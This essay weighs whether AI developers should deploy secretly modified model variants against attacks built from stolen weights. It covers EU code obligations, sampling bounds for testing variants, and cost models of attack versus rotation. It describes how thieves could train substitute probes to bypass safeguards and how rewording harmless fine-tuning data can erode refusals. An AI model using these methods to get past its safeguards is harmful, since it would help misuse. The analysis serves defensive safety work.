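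A developer may apply different secrecy policies to safeguards in the same release. Anthropic published the structure of its cybersecurity safeguard, which it had tested extensively, but concealed the one it wanted to release before making it robust. Hall and colleagues warn against the second approach, in which obscurity becomes the main protection.

Anthropic also says that a determined, highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model's biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. Fable has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to selected partners with some of the safeguards removed. The safeguards are therefore largely separate from the weights, and a thief could run the stolen model without them.

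A thief who wanted to attack the deployed Fable would still have to get past the probe and the second model. The stolen weights would help with the probe, because the thief could compute the same activations and train a substitute probe on them. Attacks that fool the substitute might also fool the real one. A secret modification to Fable's weights would make that less certain, but Anthropic would probably have to retrain its own probe for each variant.

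Anthropic's list of protections against the misuse of Mythos 5 for known chemical and biological weapons does not include such a modification. The list covers real-time classifiers, controls on who can be exempt from them, a bug bounty, threat intelligence, rapid responses to jailbreaks, and security against the theft of weights. The omission is weak evidence about what Anthropic does and no evidence about other developers. A company that altered its deployed weights to defeat attacks built on a stolen copy might well not announce it, since an attacker who knew would build attacks with a wider margin.

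## What secret variants cost in evaluation, quality and scrutiny

A safety test covers only the weights the developer ran it on. If the developer then deploys a secretly modified variant, the results are useful only to the extent that the two models behave alike, and the modification is meant to make them behave differently on some inputs. Ideally, the variant would answer ordinary requests as the base model does but fail on different attacks. Safety tests consist largely of harmful requests and known attacks, where the variant's behaviour is most likely to have changed, so the better the modification works, the less a developer can infer about the variant from tests of the base model.

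### Harmless training can weaken safety

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when all the new examples are harmless. Researchers usually cite Qi, Zeng and others (2023) for this finding. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, call it a critical failure mode, since most well-meaning developers who fine-tune a model probably don't know they are deploying a less safe one. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several possible causes. For example, safety training may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer or depend on a small share of the weights, so training on an unrelated subject could easily disturb it.

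Training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety by very different amounts. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that ordinary harmless data weakened it only modestly. They then reworded harmless instructions so that the original model tended to refuse them, and trained it to give the normal, helpful answers. Three models trained this way became much more willing to help with harmful requests.

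A smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B shows how hard it is to predict the damage. Two sets of harmless training examples had the same added words and the same answers, and differed only in where the added words were placed. Before training, the model refused 91% of the instructions in one set and 94% in the other. It failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests after training on the first set, compared with 5% after training on the second. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap is large. Evidently, a developer can't judge a variant's safety by reading its training data. A developer might even cause this kind of damage by accident while teaching a model to stop refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous.

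*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on specially selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87%. But the variants that Tan and colleagues fine-tuned for ordinary tasks still refused nearly all plainly stated harmful requests. Most harmless fine-tuning probably does little damage, but a developer has to test each variant to know whether it is an exception.

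Those tests are less reliable than they look. Fraser and colleagues found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up caused surprisingly large differences in safety scores. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety tests with incoherent text, which automated judges don't score reliably. The choice of test and judge also affected whether fine-tuning seemed to have harmed a model. Even a model with fixed weights can behave differently in different settings. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off, because a safety result for one mode may not hold for the other.

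Chance alone also makes equally safe variants look different. Suppose every variant has a 2% chance of failing each of 500 harmful requests in a test. The average variant then fails ten times, but about 25 in 1,000 will fail at least 17 times. The developer has to retest the worst scorers, because discarding them all would waste some good variants and ignoring their scores could mean deploying a bad one.

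### What the EU expects when a model changes

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the code must write a report on each model explaining why its risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification, such as further training that materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. If the cause is a deliberate change, the developer must finish the update and a full risk assessment before it releases the changed model, though it can reuse any part of the earlier assessment that still applies.

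The code doesn't mention secret variants, but it counts fine-tuned versions as versions of the same model. A developer can skip some steps, including evaluation by outsiders, if a version is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. The new version must score no higher on quick tests of capability, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm, and know of no difference that could materially increase the risk. Whether a secret variant qualifies therefore depends largely on what "materially" means. A variant with a little random noise in its weights would probably qualify. A variant fine-tuned to fail on different attacks is a harder case, because the developer would need good reason to think the new weaknesses are no worse than the old ones.

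Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

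Testing time matters most after a leak. The code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days (about four weeks) for most evaluations, whereas Skylight's researchers needed about a week to analyse and bypass Cylance's model. A developer that starts testing a replacement only after a leak may have to choose between leaving the leaked variant in service for a month and deploying one that it has barely tested. It can avoid this choice by making and testing spare variants in advance and storing them where a thief who reaches the deployed model can't reach them.

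### How much a sample of variants can show

A developer that deploys one variant at a time can test each one fully. If it makes 1,000 variants for 1,000 customers, it may be able to fully test only a random sample.

Suppose it draws 60 variants at random and all of them pass. If a share q of all variants would fail the test, the chance of this result is

(1 − q)⁶⁰.

If the failure rate q were 5%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 4.6%, so a rate that high is unlikely. The exact 95% upper bound is 4.9%. In general, n clean results give an upper bound of about 3/n, so the developer would need about 300 to lower the bound to 1% and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

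A bound of 4.9% still allows an average of 49 bad variants among 1,000 customers. That may be acceptable if the fault is minor, such as refusing too many harmless requests, and the developer can quickly replace the variant when a customer complains, but not if a bad variant would help someone build a biological weapon. An attacker can look for bad variants, and if 5% of all variants are unsafe, someone with twenty accounts has a 64% chance of holding at least one. For failures that serious, the developer should test every variant or leave the relevant safeguards unmodified.

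The calculation also assumes that the test detects every bad variant. If it detects only half of them, the upper bound doubles to almost 10%. Even with a perfect test, one failure among the 60 raises the bound to 7.7%, and the developer can't restore the original figure by replacing that variant. The result applies only to the procedure tested, so a developer that changes its training data or increases the noise has to draw a new sample.

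A reasonable compromise is to run a quick automated test on every variant and a full evaluation on a sample of them. The quick test should find the variants that fine-tuning has obviously damaged, and the full evaluation gives some idea of what the quick test misses.

### Who pays more for each new variant

Making a variant can take fairly little compute, about six processor-hours for the 7-billion-parameter models that Tan and colleagues protected with a key. But the developer also has to test and deploy it. An attacker needs only one input that works, and doesn't care whether their surrogate is safe, accurate or pleasant to use.

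Let c be what the developer pays to make, test and deploy one variant. When it replaces the old variant, an existing attack still works with probability p. If the attack fails, the attacker pays a to adapt it. Each replacement therefore takes an average of (1 − p)a from the attacker. If a working attack earns g a month, rotation makes attacking unprofitable only if the developer replaces the variant at least once every

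(1 − p)a / g months.

The figures in this table are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Illustrative figures | Rotation favours the attacker | Rotation favours the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Making a variant | $500 | $500 |
| Testing it | $20,000 | $3,000 |
| Deploying it | $1,500 | $500 |
| Developer's total per variant (c) | $22,000 | $4,000 |
| Chance that an old attack still works (p) | 75% | 5% |
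| Adapting an attack that fails (a) | $1,000 | $40,000 |
| Attacker's average cost per variant | $250 | $38,000 |
| Attacker's monthly earnings (g) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Longest time between variants that deters the attacker | 18 hours | 3.8 months |
| Developer's monthly cost at that pace | $880,000 | about $1,050 |

In the first case, the developer would have to spend $88 for every dollar it takes from the attacker. A bank that stood to lose several million dollars a month might accept this, but it could hardly test a new variant every 18 hours. In the second case, three or four new variants a year are enough.

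The value of p matters more than any other uncertain figure in the table. For language models, 75% is within the range that Tan and colleagues measured when they transferred attacks from base models to ordinary fine-tuned variants. Transfer rates as low as 5% have so far come from attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence. Monitoring can help the developer by raising a, since an attacker who needs many queries to adapt an attack will keep losing accounts.

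Attackers can share their work. If 50 attackers split the cost of adapting an attack in the second case, each pays an average of $760 per variant instead of $38,000. The developer would then have to replace the variant roughly every two days, at about $53,000 a month. A shared collection of surrogates could also raise p, because attackers can use it to build inputs that work on many variants.

Developers can also share tools. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes AI agents that examine a base model, a fine-tuned version and the training data, then rate the risk from 0 to 10. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a patch that developers can apply, without further training, to fine-tuned models whose safety has degraded. If shared tools reduced the cost of testing in the first case from $20,000 to $1,000, the developer's monthly cost would fall from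 $880,000 to $120,000. The developer would still need a new variant every 18 hours, because cheaper testing doesn't make the attacker's work harder. If many developers apply the same patch, attackers can also apply it to their surrogates.

At $3,000 per test, testing a thousand customer variants would cost $3 million, and testing a sample of 60 would cost $180,000. An attacker's costs don't grow in the same way, because an attacker who will take money from anyone can send every customer the same input.

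### Quality and support

In the better image experiments, average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point for Neo's versions and by one to two points for copies with attractors. But two variants that are each 95% accurate may disagree on as many as 10% of inputs if they make their mistakes on different inputs. A lender that used one variant in its app and another in its branches might accept an applicant in one and reject them in the other. The lender would have trouble explaining this to the applicant, particularly if it didn't know that the variants existed.

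Rotation causes the same problem over time. Customers often adjust their instructions and software to suit one version of a model, and those adjustments may stop working when the developer replaces it. The developer can announce each replacement without revealing how the new variant differs. Customers can then rerun their tests, but monthly rotation would mean monthly testing for every customer. Without an announcement, they have to work out for themselves why their product has changed.

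Secret variants also make faults harder to diagnose. When a customer reports a strange answer, support staff who use a different variant may not be able to reproduce it. They need a record of which variant produced the answer, and a way to run that variant again after the developer has retired it. The log could contain a meaningless label that only a small security team can match to a variant. If the variants differ only by random noise, the team needs to store just the base model and each seed. Full fine-tuning requires it to keep the weights of every variant or be able to repeat the training exactly. Either archive is an attractive target for attackers, like Neo's store of old versions.

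Under the European Commission's code, a developer must make an initial report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the model's weights. The final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must analyze the root cause, including the outputs that contributed to the harm, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. Investigators would struggle to write this analysis if they couldn't rerun the variant involved.

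When the developer finds a fault, it must repair every variant that shares it. At six processor-hours each, retraining 1,000 variants would take 6,000 processor-hours, and the developer would then have to test them again. Updating a separate filter that screens all customers' inputs is much faster. This is a good reason to put urgent safeguards outside the modified weights, although a filter that is the same for everyone lacks any protection that variation provides. Different copies can, however, make the first stage of an investigation easier, as in the experiments where researchers traced attack images to the copy used to make them.

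### What outsiders can no longer check

Hall and colleagues draw lessons for AI from computer security's long experience with secrecy. One is that many outsiders examining a system will find flaws its designers missed. Companies took decades to accept this, and some responded to early reports of flaws with legal threats. Many now pay for reports, and researchers usually tell the company before the public. AI developers are at an earlier stage, and many prominent AI products have terms of service that prohibit or discourage the research needed to find flaws.

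Secret variants would add a technical obstacle to the legal ones. Suppose a researcher reports an attack that works on 30% of variants. A developer's employee who tests it on one randomly chosen variant has a 70% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may close the report. Other researchers may fail to repeat the result and conclude that the first one made a mistake. Meanwhile, customers with vulnerable variants remain exposed. A developer that uses variants should therefore test each reported attack on the variant the researcher used, and then on a sample of others.

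A plausible protection that nobody tests can turn out to be weak, as happened with anonymised data. Companies removed names from sensitive datasets and assumed this made them safe to publish. From around 2000, researchers re-identified people in several such datasets, including ones from AOL and Netflix. Hall and colleagues credit these demonstrations with making organisations take the risk seriously. The research also led to differential privacy, a mathematical definition that lets designers calculate certain privacy risks. Secret modifications have no such definition yet, so confidence in them has to come from people trying to break them.

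Hall and colleagues say explicitly that openness as a principle does not require a developer to reveal every detail. They also identify a reason for secrecy in AI that they think has no good equivalent in ordinary security. Developers often train and filter models using a score that only approximates what they want, and publishing the score makes it easier to game. But in the fuller version of their paper, they point out that the flaw itself is the vulnerability, whether or not anyone has published an attack. If a modification hides a weakness from attackers who work on the base model, the developer still has to find and repair it.

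They ask instead for a clear *threat model*, a statement of which attackers a system should resist and which it won't. For a secret modification, the developer might state that it expects the change to stop most attacks built only on the stolen base model, but not those built by someone who can send 10,000 queries or who obtains the variant. The developer could publish this without helping an attacker much, and its customers would know which other protections they need.

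### How randomness hinders testing

Lucas and colleagues, who found that random defences are vulnerable to attackers who keep trying, also say these defences are difficult to evaluate. Noise that keeps changing makes it hard to tell whether the gradient is useful, and it spoils the black-box attacks that evaluators use to check for hidden weaknesses. An evaluator often has to design a special attack for each random defence, and if that attack fails, the evaluator may not know whether the defence is good or the attack is bad.

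Defences that always give the same answer to the same input can be tested more thoroughly than randomised ones. One test designed to show this picks between one and six directions in which to change an image, tries a grid of points along them, and compares the weak spots it finds with those found by a gradient attack. On an undefended classifier, one run of the gradient attack found 92% of the vulnerable images that any of the methods had found, and the grid found 98%. On a classifier with a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, the gradient attack found only 63%, while the grid found 95%. The defence had made the weak spots harder to find with a gradient but had not removed them.

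A secret variant with fixed weights is easier to evaluate than a defence that draws new noise for each input. Evaluators who have the weights can use the grid test or any other method, because the variant doesn't change while they work. Outsiders without the weights have more trouble, especially if the service sends successive requests to different variants. Lucas and colleagues advise giving evaluators a fixed version of any random defence, and a developer could likewise let them stay on one variant.

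Lucas and colleagues did not test secret variants, and they suggest further research on how much an attacker gains from knowing a fixed random seed. Randomised smoothing was just as robust when the noise was fixed and known to the attackers, so secrecy apparently added nothing to that defence. Testing a secret modification both with and without knowledge of the secret would show whether secrecy makes it more robust.

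### Publishing the method and keeping the variant secret

A developer can answer many of these objections by following Kerckhoffs's principle, which here means publishing how it makes and tests variants and keeping secret only which one is in use. Outsiders can then make and attack their own variants. If the defence fails against people who know the method, the developer learns that the defence depended on keeping the method secret.

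Security companies have long run public tests of this kind. Hall and colleagues mention RSA, which offered prizes in the 1990s for finding weaknesses in its encryption. Contestants tried to factor numbers RSA had published for the purpose, so customers didn't have to hand over their own keys. A model developer could likewise publish a few variants it will never deploy and pay for attacks that also work on new variants. This is easiest if the base model is already public. If thieves have the base model but the public doesn't, publishing variants would give many more people something close to it, so the developer would have to restrict the test to researchers it trusts.

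Auditors can examine information that the developer can't publish. Under the European Commission's code, the AI Office receives the model report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer can remove details that would make its safeguards less effective. Outside evaluators must have procedures for protecting information and must agree to keep commercial secrets. The developer must give them adequate access, which may include the model's internal activations and gradients and a version with as few safeguards as possible. The AI Office has also published a European Commission workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be.

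Any auditor who receives a deployed variant might leak it, and if the developer replaces the variant after the audit, the auditor has tested weights that nobody uses. The auditor can instead draw 60 variants using the developer's procedure, test them and destroy them. The 95% bound then applies to the deployed variants as long as they come from the same procedure. If some of the 60 leak, the attacker doesn't gain white-box access to any deployed model, but does gain extra surrogates, which made attacks on Neo's later versions more successful.

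The auditor also needs to know that the developer uses the procedure it described. The developer can, for example, give the auditor a hash of each deployed variant's weights. An inspector who later visits the data centre can then check that the file in service matches the hash, and rebuild a few variants from their seeds. Rebuilding works best for variants made with random noise, since an inspector may not be able to reproduce a fine-tuning run exactly.

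A few auditors can't replace a large community of researchers, and access alone doesn't make the auditors' conclusions sound. Martino Lena argues that safety claims depend on choices that developers don't currently have to disclose as such, including what counts as conclusive evidence and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. For secret variants, the choices include how many to test, how to sample them and how bad a result must be to count as a failure. A developer could publish all of this without telling an attacker anything useful about the deployed variant.
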